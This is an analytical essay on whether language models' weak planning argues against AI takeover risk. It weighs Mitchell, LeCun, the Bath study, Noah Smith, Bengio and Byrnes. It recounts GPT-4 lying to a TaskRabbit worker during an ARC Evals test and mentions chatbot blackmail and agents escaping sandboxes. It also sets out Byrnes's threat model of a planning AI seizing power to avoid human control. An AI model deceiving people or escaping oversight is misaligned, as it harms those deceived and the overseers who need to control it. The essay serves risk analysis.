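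Researchers call these counterfactual tasks, because they change an assumption that usually holds but keep the reasoning the same. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) use the example of addition in base nine, where columns carry at nine instead of ten. In ordinary arithmetic 36 + 45 is 81. In base nine it is 82, because six and five make one nine and two left over. The method of adding columns and carrying is the same. A system that has the general method should do about as well in either base, but one that has mostly absorbed familiar sums will do worse in base nine. GPT-4 and the other models they tested did worse on the altered tasks, though usually better than chance. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models' ability depended at least partly on the usual conditions, and the better-than-chance scores suggest that some of it transferred.

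As with Mystery Blocksworld, the altered task may be harder even for a good reasoner. The human scores in Lewis and Mitchell's study help test this explanation. If people can handle the new alphabet and the models can't, extra difficulty alone is a less convincing explanation for the models' poor results.

Part of the fall in scores could still come from models losing their place in the shuffled alphabet. A solver has to find a letter in a list and step along to the next one, and a model might fail at this even if it understands the analogy. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied to their critics with evidence that language models could also solve the altered problems. The fall in scores is good evidence that the models of 2023 reasoned less reliably than people on unfamiliar material, but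 it does little to show that they had no capacity for analogy.

These experiments also bear only indirectly on planning, because a ConceptARC puzzle calls for one rule and one answer, not a sequence of actions. They are still relevant because a practical planner often has to handle situations it hasn't seen before. An AI system trying to gain power against opposition would face many such situations, so a real inability to generalize would be stronger evidence against takeover than a poor Blocksworld score is, but only for as long as the inability lasted.

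### Arguments about risk that rely on weak AI

On 22 June 2023, at the Munk Debate in Toronto, Mitchell and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued against the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio argued for it. The Hub (2023), a Canadian news outlet, interviewed all four beforehand. Mitchell's arguments in that interview depend on what AI could do at the time, some much more than others.

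Mitchell began with a story that had worried many readers. The New York Times had reported that GPT-4 hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, and lied to the worker about being a robot. Mitchell said this was "not at all what happened". By her account, GPT-4 couldn't hire anyone or even reach the web, and a person typed everything in and suggested using TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do small jobs.

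The story came from a test in which ARC Evals, a research group unconnected with Chollet's puzzles, checked what GPT-4 could do as an agent. The transcript, published as *The TaskRabbit example*, supports Mitchell on several points. The opening prompt told GPT-4 that it couldn't solve CAPTCHAs and that its task was to hire a person to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service. It also supplied a TaskRabbit login, a false name and a debit card with a $250 balance. A researcher acted as the web browser, carrying out the model's commands and typing back what the page showed.

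GPT-4 wrote the job advertisement, offered $20, chose a worker and answered the worker's questions. The worker opened the account, but logging in required another CAPTCHA. GPT-4 proposed delegating this to another copy of itself, which would not have helped. The researcher deleted that thought and added a hint that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs, and GPT-4 then asked the worker.

The worker then jokingly asked GPT-4 whether it was a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, a lie nobody had suggested. The scheme failed because the CAPTCHA had expired by the time GPT-4 went to submit the answer.

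Mitchell was right that newspaper readers got an exaggerated idea of GPT-4's independence. People supplied the goal, the basic method and one crucial step. But she understated the model's role, since it chose the individual actions, wrote the messages and came up with the deception. An argument based on human help also becomes weaker once agents can do such jobs without it.

The interviewer, Rudyard Griffiths, described a future in which companies and governments keep handing decisions to AI because those that do outperform those that don't. Mitchell doubted that AI would become capable and autonomous enough "in any near future" to replace people in every part of life. She also thought that models lacked much of what people know, because people learn from infancy by acting on the world, and much of that knowledge is never written down. Like her answer discussed above, this one depends on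 a forecast that AI will remain limited, so neither would hold if AI overcame those limits.

### Arguments that don't rely on weak AI

Other parts of Mitchell's case would hold even if AI reasoned perfectly. One is that current systems "have no agency of their own" and no desires, because they are tools that people use. Better reasoning would not give them desires.

The weakness of this argument is that it assumes a dangerous system must want things the way a person does. Carlsmith's agentic planning requires objectives but not desires, and someone else can supply the objectives. In the CAPTCHA test, for example, GPT-4 presumably did not want an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service, but it lied to a stranger while trying to get one because its prompt had set that task. Mitchell also limited her claim to the present, saying that nobody could know what AI would be like in 500 years. Her claim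 therefore does not rule out developers later building systems that pursue goals more persistently.

Griffiths suggested that AI might cause an already fragile civilization to collapse. Mitchell agreed that AI could spread disinformation, amplify bias and perhaps disrupt economies, but did not think any of these would threaten humanity's existence. Drawing on her work on complex systems, which have many interacting parts, she said that such systems are resilient as well as fragile, and that the layers of institutions and technology in modern society protect it from sudden shocks.

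Better AI would not directly refute the claim that society is resilient, but it would make the claim harder to defend. Much of the evidence for resilience comes from shocks that did not adapt, such as droughts. A capable opponent would look for weak points, for example by waiting until a country's food reserves ran low. How much protection resilience gives therefore depends on how capable the AI is, and Mitchell's confidence in resilience may have come partly from her low opinion of the models of 2023.

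When asked which of her opponents' arguments she took most seriously, Mitchell chose misuse, calling a malicious person using AI "the only plausible one" of the scenarios. But she doubted that AI would give such people a new and uniquely powerful way to destroy humanity, again because of society's resilience, and she expected governments to regulate it successfully. An AI that can't reason well is less useful to a would-be mass murderer, so progress in reasoning increases this danger. Misuse could also lead to takeover, because a malicious person could tell an AI agent to seize power for itself.

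Mitchell had made a very different argument in an earlier Munk podcast debate with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. People who worry about AI often imagine a machine that pursues a trivial goal with disastrous results. According to a listener's account, *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, Mitchell answered that a machine that used up all the energy in the universe to complete a simple task would lack ordinary common sense, so it would be a mistake to call it superhumanly intelligent. She argued that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people meant by an incomplete instruction.

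Russell replied that a powerful system could pursue harmful goals as well as beneficial ones, and that what people value is very hard to write down as a single objective. According to the listener, the two were using "intelligent" in different senses. Russell meant the ability to steer events toward many kinds of goal, while Mitchell's sense included something like helpfulness. If the definition requires common sense, a machine that ruinously used up the universe's energy wouldn't count as intelligent, but it would still have used up that energy.

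A commenter on the account raised a stronger objection. A capable AI might well learn to distinguish what people say from what they mean, yet have no reason to revise its own goals to match. Its understanding would not prevent a disaster unless it also cared about what people wanted. People sometimes learn that their parents hoped they would want something different in life, and their own wishes don't change. A good con artist knows exactly what the victim wants but doesn't care about it.

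If anything, the common-sense argument depends on machines reasoning well, since Mitchell's point is that a sufficiently intelligent machine would know better. Its weakness is the assumption that a machine that knows what people mean will also care about it. Better reasoning doesn't supply that motivation, so developers would have to train the system to act on what people mean, and then find out whether the training had worked.

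### Mitchell's views in 2025 and 2026

By March 2025 Mitchell wasn't sure it was meaningful to ask whether AI systems really think. She said in *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, a public conversation at Princeton with the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, that she doubted this because words like "thinking" and "reasoning" have no precise scientific meaning. She still expected a system with a body to learn far more efficiently, but called this an intuition she had no proof for. She had been surprised by how much models had learned from language alone.

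Mitchell's main description of AI in 2026 is "jagged intelligence", a phrase already in use for systems that do very well on some problems and fail on others that look similar. Her June 2026 essay in The Yale Review, *Jagged Intelligence*, illustrates it with a problem from researchers at Apple. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's are rather small. The total is 190 because size doesn't affect the count, but adding irrelevant details like this made several models' scores drop dramatically. The example shows how models up to 2025 could fail, but it can't establish how often the models of late 2026 do.

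Mitchell's earlier argument to Russell assumed that great intelligence and common sense would arrive together. That assumption is in tension with her later point about jaggedness, that one skill often predicts related skills in people but not in AI. If so, a system could be brilliant at programming or persuasion and still lack the common sense to see that it was causing a disaster.

AI's success in mathematics has also made Mitchell's older tests harder to apply. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), a July interview, she discussed an AI solution to Paul Erdős's long-standing unit distance problem. The solution joined two parts of mathematics in a new way, and Mitchell called that kind of combination creative. She added that she no longer knew how to talk about transferring a skill to new material when a model has trained on nearly everything in a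 field. Researchers can use a shuffled alphabet as a test only because they can be fairly sure it is unfamiliar to the model. An open problem is unfamiliar in a stronger sense, because the training text contains no finished solution to retrieve.

Mitchell still holds that AI systems lack wishes of their own. The Yale Review essay says that a language model has "no self-generated desires or motivations", and it sympathetically describes scholars who compare AI to a library or a printing press. On this view, AI should be regulated much as new medical devices are. People who see AI as an agent that might go "rogue" tend to want stricter measures, such as limits on the computing power used in training.

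She accepts that chatbots behave badly. In a July 2025 post, *Lying, gaslighting, & blackmailing*, Mitchell (2025) announced a column for the journal Science on why they were "misbehaving in all kinds of ways". That September she criticized the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman for writing that chatbots pursue hidden agendas. According to The Decoder's *Melanie Mitchell accuses NYT columnist Thomas Friedman of "magical thinking" about AI*, she argued that training data could explain the examples. That is a reasonable answer to claims that chatbots have a secret will, but it is less reassuring about the behavior itself, because a model that learned blackmail from stories could still send a real threat if someone gave it access to an email account.

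## Those who concluded that language models are no existential threat

Yann LeCun, Mitchell's partner in the Munk Debate, relied far more than she did on the claim that language models can't plan. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, for work on neural networks. In 2023 and 2024, LeCun, the economics writer Noah Smith and a research team at two universities all told the public not to fear extinction from language models, each citing something the models couldn't do. Only the research team came close to asserting every premise of the argument that language models cannot plan and so pose no takeover risk.

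### What LeCun meant by planning

LeCun told TIME in January 2024 that language models "can't plan anything other than things they've been trained on". He concluded that they were useful but not a path to human-level intelligence. In the same interview he stood by his description of existential risk from AI as "preposterous".

Yann LeCun's standard example of planning is a trip from his New York office to Paris, which he describes in *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, a set of excerpts from an early 2024 podcast. To catch a plane, the traveler has to get to the airport. That requires finding a taxi, which requires getting down to the street, which requires standing up and walking to the elevator. Nobody could plan every muscle movement of the trip in advance, because nobody knows beforehand how long the taxi will take. People make a rough plan and work out the details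 on the way. LeCun calls this hierarchical planning, and he said that nobody knew how to train an AI system to learn the levels of detail it requires.

This is practical planning, so LeCun's version of premise 2 doesn't depend on whether Blocksworld scores generalize to the wider world. But in these interviews he supported it mainly with general arguments about how the models work, whereas Kambhampati had test results.

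One of those arguments is that language models lack a world model, meaning something that takes the present situation and a possible action and predicts the situation that would follow. The Blocksworld rule for adding and deleting facts does this for blocks, but a person had to write it. LeCun wants machines to learn such predictions by watching the world, as babies do, because he thinks text contains too little information. He compared the two sources in bytes:

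- A large model's training text runs to about 10 trillion tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to get through it.
- A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes a second, the child has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes, some 50 times as much.

LeCun's comparison is weaker than it looks. A child who stares at a wall for an hour takes in billions of bytes and learns almost nothing. The compiler of the podcast excerpts also found an estimate of the optic nerve's capacity about ten times lower than LeCun's. People who have been blind from birth can also plan a trip to Paris. LeCun could reply, as he said on the podcast, that touch supplies about as much data as vision, but then the quantity of data matters less than whether it comes from contact with the world.

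### The compounding-error argument

LeCun also argued that language models tend to go wrong as their answers get longer. Each token a model writes has some chance of taking the answer outside the range of reasonable ones. If the answer can never get back, its chance of still being reasonable shrinks with every token. For a task of *n* steps, with the same chance *e* of a fatal error at each one:

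chance of success = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

If each step has a 1 percent chance of a fatal error, a 200-step task succeeds about 13 percent of the time. The result depends heavily on the error rate.

| Chance of a fatal error per step | 50 steps | 200 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61% | 13% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

The formula requires errors to be independent, so that a mistake is equally likely at every step whatever happened before. LeCun himself called this "a very strong assumption". Suppose a model misunderstands one task in ten and then has a 10 percent chance of a fatal error at each step, but makes no fatal errors on the other nine. The average error rate across the tasks is still 1 percent per step, yet the model completes about 90 percent of its 200-step tasks, because all its fatal errors occur in the tasks it misunderstands.

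The formula also assumes that nothing corrects errors. A bookkeeper who mistypes one entry in a hundred will almost never get through a thousand entries without a mistake, but the books still balance because the bookkeeper checks them. An agent can likewise check its own code by running tests. If it catches and repairs nine out of ten mistakes that would otherwise be fatal, a 1 percent error rate becomes 0.1 percent, and its chance of finishing 200 steps rises from 13 percent to 82 percent. LeCun's traveler also relies on correction, replanning on the way to the airport when a guess about traffic turns out to be wrong.

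The argument applies to a model that has to write a long answer in one pass without checking it, which is roughly how Kambhampati's group first tested GPT-4. It applies much less to a reasoning model, which can write that its last step was wrong and go back, or to an agent. Newer models have written very long valid plans, which would have been very unlikely if every action carried a 1 percent chance of uncorrected error.

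### Why LeCun wasn't worried

LeCun expected that AI would eventually be able to plan. Before the June 2023 debate, he told The Hub that autoregressive language models, which generate each token from the ones before it, would disappear within five years. He bet that their replacements would be more controllable and able to reason and perhaps plan. On the podcast he predicted that many dialogue systems would gain the ability to plan their answers "over the next few years", though he thought human-level AI was at least a decade away and probably much more.

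LeCun accepted premise 2 and only part of premise 3. He thought that language models would not lead to human-level AI, but he expected planning machines to follow them and was trying to build some himself. His conclusion therefore rested on his expectation that engineers will build AI to be subservient, rather than on an inability to plan. "We set their goals", he told TIME. He described to Fridman how designers could build guardrails, such as a rule to obey humans, into the objectives that future systems pursue.

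LeCun expected AI safety work to be gradual. Systems as smart as a cat would come first, and engineers would improve the guardrails as the systems became more capable. If a system went rogue anyway, better-behaved AI would act as a police force against it. He said in June 2023 that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, because in each case the technology did not exist yet (Fortune, 2023).

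The models' inability to plan mainly left more time for this work. When TIME asked about criminals misusing AI, LeCun answered that current systems could only repeat roughly what was already public, but added that "future systems are a different story".

LeCun was also less reassuring about language models than his reputation suggests. He told The Hub that they were "intrinsically unsafe" and would remain so if scaling them up produced human-level intelligence, which he didn't expect. By his account, people who do expect it have good reason to worry. Anyone who relies on his confidence about safety therefore also has to accept his forecast about which kind of AI will succeed.

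### LeCun's position in 2026

The five-year bet runs until June 2028, but so far it is going badly. In October 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) still described the models behind everyday chatbots as systems that predict the next word. LeCun had expected systems that spend more effort on harder problems to have a design "extremely different" from autoregressive models. Reasoning models do this by writing more text, one token after another. LeCun's own description allowed for this, since he had noted on the podcast that a model's total computation grows with the length of its answer.

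LeCun still holds that language models won't lead to real intelligence. He told Meta in November 2025 that he was leaving, and he raised a reported $1 billion for AMI Labs, which builds world models, according to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he pointed out that no robot could do what a ten-year-old can do without training, and that no car could drive itself everywhere, although teenagers learn to drive in hours.

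He now concedes more, though. In 2024 he said that language models "can't really reason". By Nam's account, he now says they excel at coding and mathematics because such tasks involve predictable sequences. That is a strange description of new mathematics. Nobody could have predicted the AI solution to Erdős's unit distance problem, which Mitchell called creative, by continuing the existing literature in the most likely way. A computer can also often check the answers in coding and mathematics, so developers can reward a model for being right.

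LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was still not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. She asked about recent incidents with rogue agents, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. LeCun said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain AI systems during tests. His explanation doesn't depend on agents being unable to plan.

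LeCun hasn't entirely dropped the argument that AI is too weak to take over. In Seoul he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity, according to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). On the same day he also presented this weakness as a safety problem, saying that a system that acts has to be able to predict the consequences of its actions, or nobody can be sure that it will act safely. The two remarks are compatible, since a system can be too weak to take over and still do damage. Kambhampati's group had the same worry about agents that act without planning.

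### The Bath and Darmstadt announcement

The strongest dismissal came from the University of Bath's press office, which announced in August 2024 that language models "pose no existential threat to humanity" because they can't learn independently or acquire new skills (University of Bath, 2024). The announcement was about a study by Harish Tayyar Madabushi, a computer scientist at Bath, and a team led by Iryna Gurevych at the Technical University of Darmstadt in Germany.

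The team studied emergent abilities, meaning a model's success at tasks it has never seen before. For example, language models can answer questions about social situations, although nobody trained them specifically to do so. Some researchers took this to mean that the models knew about such situations. After thousands of experiments, the team concluded that a combination of memory, skill with language and in-context learning could explain these results. In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, like the solved problem that Kambhampati's group gave GPT-4.

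The study was meant to address the fear, as Tayyar Madabushi described it, that larger models might unpredictably acquire "hazardous abilities including reasoning and planning", which is close to premise 1. Tayyar Madabushi said the experiments showed that complex reasoning had not emerged, which supplied premise 2. For premise 3, Bath forecast that as the models grew they would write more sophisticated language and follow detailed prompts better, but were "highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills". In practice, the conclusion meant that developers could keep deploying language models "without safety concerns", apart from misuse, and Tayyar Madabushi thought it premature to regulate them because of existential risk.

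The inference from the experiments to safety is weak even without the forecast. Bath said that models can't master new skills without explicit instruction and are therefore "inherently controllable, predictable and safe". But a model that only follows instructions is no safer than the instructions it gets. Attributing an ability to in-context learning also doesn't show that the ability is limited. If a model can pick up an unfamiliar task from three examples, a person who wants it to do something dangerous can supply the examples.

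Gurevych claimed much less, saying in both universities' announcements that "our results do not mean that AI is not a threat at all". In her view, the team had shown that there was no evidence that the complex thinking skills behind particular threats emerge, and that people could control the models' learning very well. TU Darmstadt's *LLMs* (2024) described independent, complex thinking as "not (yet) possible" in its headline. Bath's opening sentence omitted the "yet" and presented a lack of evidence for one kind of danger as a conclusion about extinction.

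The forecast was soon out of date. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, a month after the announcement. By early 2026, Bengio and colleagues were treating reasoning models as an established type of system in their international survey. By that autumn, even LeCun was saying that language models excelled at mathematics.

Bath's defenders could point out that the forecast was about models growing larger. Reasoning models needed extra training, so complex reasoning may indeed not have come from size alone. But even if the forecast was correct in this sense, it isn't reassuring. A government deciding whether to regulate needs to know whether AI will become able to reason and plan, and it matters much less whether the ability appears unexpectedly or because a company trained for it. Gurevych's claim about control is more defensible, since deliberate training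 is a form of control. But developers can use that control to produce the abilities that Tayyar Madabushi called hazardous, and they had strong commercial reasons to do so.

### Noah Smith's essay

In early March 2023, days before OpenAI released GPT-4, Smith (2023) argued from a different limitation in *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race*. He claimed that chatbots had no plausible way to cause human extinction because they only produce text, and only when someone prompts them. Left running, a model would probably just keep producing text. He declined to argue about whether chatbots could reason or plan, because such debates quickly turn into arguments over what the words mean.

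Smith listed six ways humanity could die out fairly quickly: nuclear war, bioweapons, other weapons or disasters on the scale of an asteroid strike, mass suicide, extermination by robots, and environmental catastrophe. He then looked for ways a language model could cause them.

- **Direct control of weapons or robots.** A launch officer would have to ask a chatbot whether to fire and then obey it, which would be an absurd way to run a nuclear force. Robots don't act by reading text either, unless someone builds them to.
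- **Teaching people to make weapons.** A chatbot could only pass on methods that a determined person could find with a search engine, and its false statements might get the terrorists blown up.
- **Persuading people to destroy themselves.** Cults, drugs and despots already do this, so safeguards that couldn't survive a persuasive chatbot would fail sooner or later anyway. And a rogue chatbot would probably give some other terrible advice first, which would put people on their guard.

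Smith's last point depends on premise 2, although he didn't state that premise. A chatbot that offered bad advice at random would give itself away, but one that could plan would have every reason to be helpful until people trusted it.

He did reject premise 3, at least as a certainty. He allowed that engineers might one day combine many programs into an artificial general intelligence, and that such a system "might indeed kill us all". His essay therefore gives a reason not to fear the chatbots of March 2023, which few people feared would directly cause extinction, but it offers little reassurance about later systems.

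About three years later, in *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, Smith wrote that he had probably been right about the models of early 2023 but had confused chatbots with the technology behind them. Code is also a language, so a system that produces text can write and run programs, and developers had turned language models into agents that do this from start to finish. In a footnote, he credited the change mainly to reinforcement learning with automatic checking, which let models benefit from more computing time on each answer. The same development made the Bath forecast outdated.

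His search-engine argument also looked weaker. Smith cited a test in which virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1 percent on difficult questions about troubleshooting laboratory work in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent. A list of published methods doesn't provide troubleshooting help. A good score on written questions doesn't show that a novice could make a virus with a model's help, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the model merely finds documents faster.

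Smith now worries most about a terrorist getting an AI to design a set of extremely lethal viruses and hack into automated laboratories to make them. He worries less about AI disabling the software that runs farm machinery and causing mass starvation, because people could probably use another company's AI to repair the damage. He still thinks a robot army is unlikely any time soon, since AI will need people to act for it in the physical world for years.

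## The reply that present limits say little about future AI

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, argued against him in the Munk Debate, but the two mostly agreed about what language models couldn't do. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who thought the models were a dead end, mostly agreed with them. Bengio and Byrnes still considered the risk to humanity serious because they worried about the systems that would come next.

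### Bengio's missing ingredient

Bengio told The Hub before the debate that he did not think GPT-4 was dangerous by itself. He compared its thinking to human intuition, saying that it responds without deliberating first and that its responses are usually good but sometimes completely wrong. He said it lacked System 2, psychologists' term for slow, deliberate thought, and he also listed reasoning and planning among the gaps.

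But many people were working on those gaps. Bengio said they might find the missing ingredients in a few years or in decades, and that preparation should start either way because societies adapt slowly. *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (Bengio, 2023), published two days after the debate, answers an imaginary skeptic who says that AI lacks fundamental pieces. Bengio agrees, but gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 20 years for superhuman AI, citing the money going into the field and its unexpectedly fast progress.

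The skeptic objects that researchers often think they are close to their goal, only to find another obstacle. Bengio grants this too, and says his concern never assumed that making models bigger would be enough. There may or may not be a major obstacle that nobody has seen yet.

Bengio's dates deserve some suspicion. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), he wrote that his estimate had come down from "decades to centuries" partly because he had spent over two years on a method that might close the System 2 gap. That work gave him inside knowledge, but people also tend to overrate their own projects. His argument does not depend on the dates, since it requires only that nobody could rule out an early arrival.

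A year later, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Bengio still accepted that chatbots didn't reason and plan as well as people. He pointed out that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, already planned better than people, though programmers had to give it the rules of the game. The missing step was to combine that ability with GPT-4's broad knowledge. He also objected to discussions that assume AI's abilities will stay where they are. OpenAI's first reasoning model came out two months later, but it didn't fully close the gap with people. In a later talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio said the best models were still furthest behind people in planning, especially on longer tasks.

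### Why a dead end for language models is not the end of the risk

Byrnes granted the skeptics even more in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), where he predicted that language models would never become the kind of AI that radically changes the world. He kept most of his reasons to himself because he feared they would help someone build that kind of AI. He answered "No no no, a million times no" to the question of whether his prediction made worries about extinction foolish. People had made the case for worrying long before language models existed. Byrnes said he would be slightly less worried if he thought language models could become that kind of AI.

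One of Byrnes's examples is an essay by the writer Venkatesh Rao, who argued that a language model couldn't become a powerful agent but an AI trained in a robot body could. Rao treated this as a reason to stop worrying. Byrnes replied that if Rao was right, people would obviously build AIs with robot bodies sooner or later, so the discussion should be about whether those AIs would be dangerous.

In a comment on the post, Byrnes allowed that language models might be strong enough to take over despite their deficiencies, though he thought it unlikely. In June 2026 he broadly stood by the post but regretted the word "plateau". He compared language models to chess programs, which keep getting better but still aren't going to take over the world. He expects language models to keep lacking something important too, however much they improve at other things. According to *Interview with Steven Byrnes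 on his mainline takeoff*, he still puts a high probability on disaster from a different kind of AI.

The motion at the Munk Debate didn't specify an AI method or a date. Byrnes complained that all four speakers kept discussing how soon dangerous AI would arrive and whether language models would lead to it. If astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit Earth in 2123, he wrote, nobody would hesitate to call it an existential threat. Astronomers can calculate a meteor's course, but nobody can do that for AI, so the comparison shows only that a threat can be real even if it is a century away.

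Mitchell argued in the debate that dangerous AI would not come in the foreseeable future. Byrnes thought nobody should be 99 percent sure that any ability was more than 30 years away, or 99 percent sure that it was less. Thirty years earlier, deep learning, the method behind today's language models, had been an obscure specialty, and people bragged about home computers with eight megabytes of memory. Critics said that AI lacked an understanding of causes, a grasp of physics, or a body and a social life, but researchers were already working on each of these.

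Someone later reminded Byrnes that AI had stagnated for long periods before, so continued progress wasn't guaranteed. He agreed, but said that a guarantee was the wrong threshold. People prepare for many things that may not happen, and 30 years is well within the period that governments consider when planning for climate change.

### The danger in LeCun's planning design

LeCun expected that machines would be able to plan, and had sketched a design for one in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Byrnes (2023) argued in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that this design would probably produce an AI that tried to escape human control.

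In LeCun's design, a fixed Intrinsic Cost module works alongside the world model and scores how uncomfortable each situation is for the machine, much as pain and hunger do for an animal. A second module, the critic, learns to estimate future discomfort. The system then searches for the actions that will keep its discomfort lowest over the long run. The machine's goals therefore depend on what its designers put into the cost module, and LeCun gave only brief suggestions about what that should be.

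A robot might be designed with a drive like hunger, triggered by a low battery. If it plans well, it will work out that people might decline to recharge it, and that it would be safer with a power supply nobody else controlled. Engineers don't have to give it a desire for control, because the desire for a full battery is enough once it can plan far enough ahead. Researchers call this pattern instrumental convergence, because many different goals make the same steps useful, such as staying switched on and gathering resources. Leaving out hunger wouldn't fix the problem, since a machine whose goal was to invent a better solar cell would have similar reasons to stay in control of its situation.

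LeCun also suggested that the machine should find other people's joy rewarding. Byrnes imagined a simple version in which people rate video clips by how happy the humans in them look, and a neural network learns to rate new clips. Such a machine might score very well by strapping people into beds with heroin drips, where they would thank it repeatedly. The network and the critic both learn from familiar situations, and both will make mistakes about strange ones. A good planner is likely to find those mistakes because it searches a huge range of unusual actions for whatever scores best, while a poor planner would seldom come across them. On this account, giving AI the planning ability that language models lack would also create much of the danger.

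Byrnes admitted that he had to guess at what LeCun had in mind. His argument shows that the problem is unsolved, but not that it can't be solved. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to his post, suggested changes to the design that might help. Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists, since human brains work in roughly this way and people are often kind. He fears that researchers will learn to build the planner before they learn to make it care about people.

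LeCun told The Hub that if engineers couldn't make such machines safe, they wouldn't build them, just as they gave up on nuclear-powered cars. Byrnes compared this kind of reassurance to an outsider calling fires a small problem. An outsider can reasonably say that because fires rarely spread through modern cities, but a fire chief can't, because fires stay contained only as long as someone treats them as a large problem. LeCun was in the chief's position because he was designing the machines.

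### How much a present deficit should count

Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, a summary of the debate, at first gave Bengio's estimate of existential risk as 10 to 50 percent. Bengio corrected this in a comment. The figure was for the arrival of superhuman AI, and it came from a show of hands at a workshop. The two estimates are easy to confuse, but one is only a factor in the other:

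risk by a given date = chance of a capable planner by then × chance of takeover given one

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Someone in 2023 who hasn't yet seen any planning tests pictures 100 equally likely futures. In 20 of them, a capable planner arrives within three years. In another 40, it arrives after three years but within 20 years. In the last 40, it takes longer or never arrives. If a capable planner would have a 10 percent chance of taking over, the risk of takeover is 2 percent over three years and 6 percent over 20 years.

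Then the models of 2023 fail the tests. If a capable planner were less than three years away, the models would probably have done better, so suppose they fail in only 6 of the 20 futures where one arrives that soon. Suppose they fail in all of the other 80, because a technology usually doesn't work many years before it arrives. That leaves 86 futures in which the models fail. A planner arrives within three years in 6 of them and within 20 years in 46.

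| Period | Chance of a planner before the tests | Chance after the tests | Takeover risk before | Takeover risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 20% | 7% | 2% | 0.7% |
| 20 years | 60% | 53% | 6% | 5.3% |

So the failure is a good reason to worry less about the next three years, but not about the next 20. The 20-year figure depends somewhat on the assumptions. If the failure also ruled out 10 of the 40 middle futures, the chance of a planner within 20 years would be 47 percent.

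Suppose a skeptic wants the 20-year risk below one in 10,000. If a planner would still have a 10 percent chance of taking over, the chance of a planner would have to fall below 0.1 percent. Test results alone could lower it that far only if the models of 2023 had less than one chance in 1,500 of failing when a planner was coming by 2043. That is far too much to expect of models tested 20 years earlier. For example, no program could write a decent essay on request in 2003, 19 years before ChatGPT appeared.

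The skeptic therefore needs a forecast as well, for example that language models are a dead end and that their replacement is decades away. Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, accepted the first half for the sake of argument and estimated the second with Lindy's law. This rule of thumb says that whatever has lasted *t* years will probably last about as long again. In one common form:

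chance that it ends within *x* more years = *x* / (*t* + *x*)

The design behind language models was nine years old in 2026, so the rule gives a 25 percent chance of an equally important advance within three years. For an advance as big as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25 percent in a little over five years. Multiplying 25 percent by the illustrative 10 percent chance of takeover gives a risk of 2.5 percent, even if language models add nothing to it. The rule is crude, and Alexander's use of it assumes that AI needs only one more advance. Someone who thinks it needs three would get a lower figure.

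Bengio's FAQ contains a longer version of the product, which covers deliberate misuse as well as takeover:

risk = A × [1 − (1 − B) × (1 − C)] × (1 − D)

The risk of an AI catastrophe can be estimated from four probabilities. A is the chance that within ten years people will know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford. If they do, B is the chance that someone gives it a catastrophic goal, and C is the chance that someone makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. D is the chance that existing defenses hold. A catastrophe requires A, either B or C, and the failure of those defenses. If A is 20 percent, B and C are independent and 50 percent each, and D is 80 percent, the risk is 3 percent. Evidence that today's models plan badly mainly affects the estimate of A.

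LeCun's low estimate came from the later factors. According to von Wendt's summary of the debate, LeCun thought human-level AI was possible but compared the risk to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity. A figure that small requires great confidence that people will keep such AI under control, and planning tests on language models don't support that confidence.

### Timing and the burden of proof

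Skeptics can fairly reply that if a danger needs no date and no known method, people can find one in almost any technology, and nobody can prepare for all of them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments have to set priorities and don't worry much about alien invasions. They regard estimates of AI risk as speculation that looks respectable because it is expressed in numbers. That criticism applies to the 10 percent chance of takeover above, which has no data behind it.

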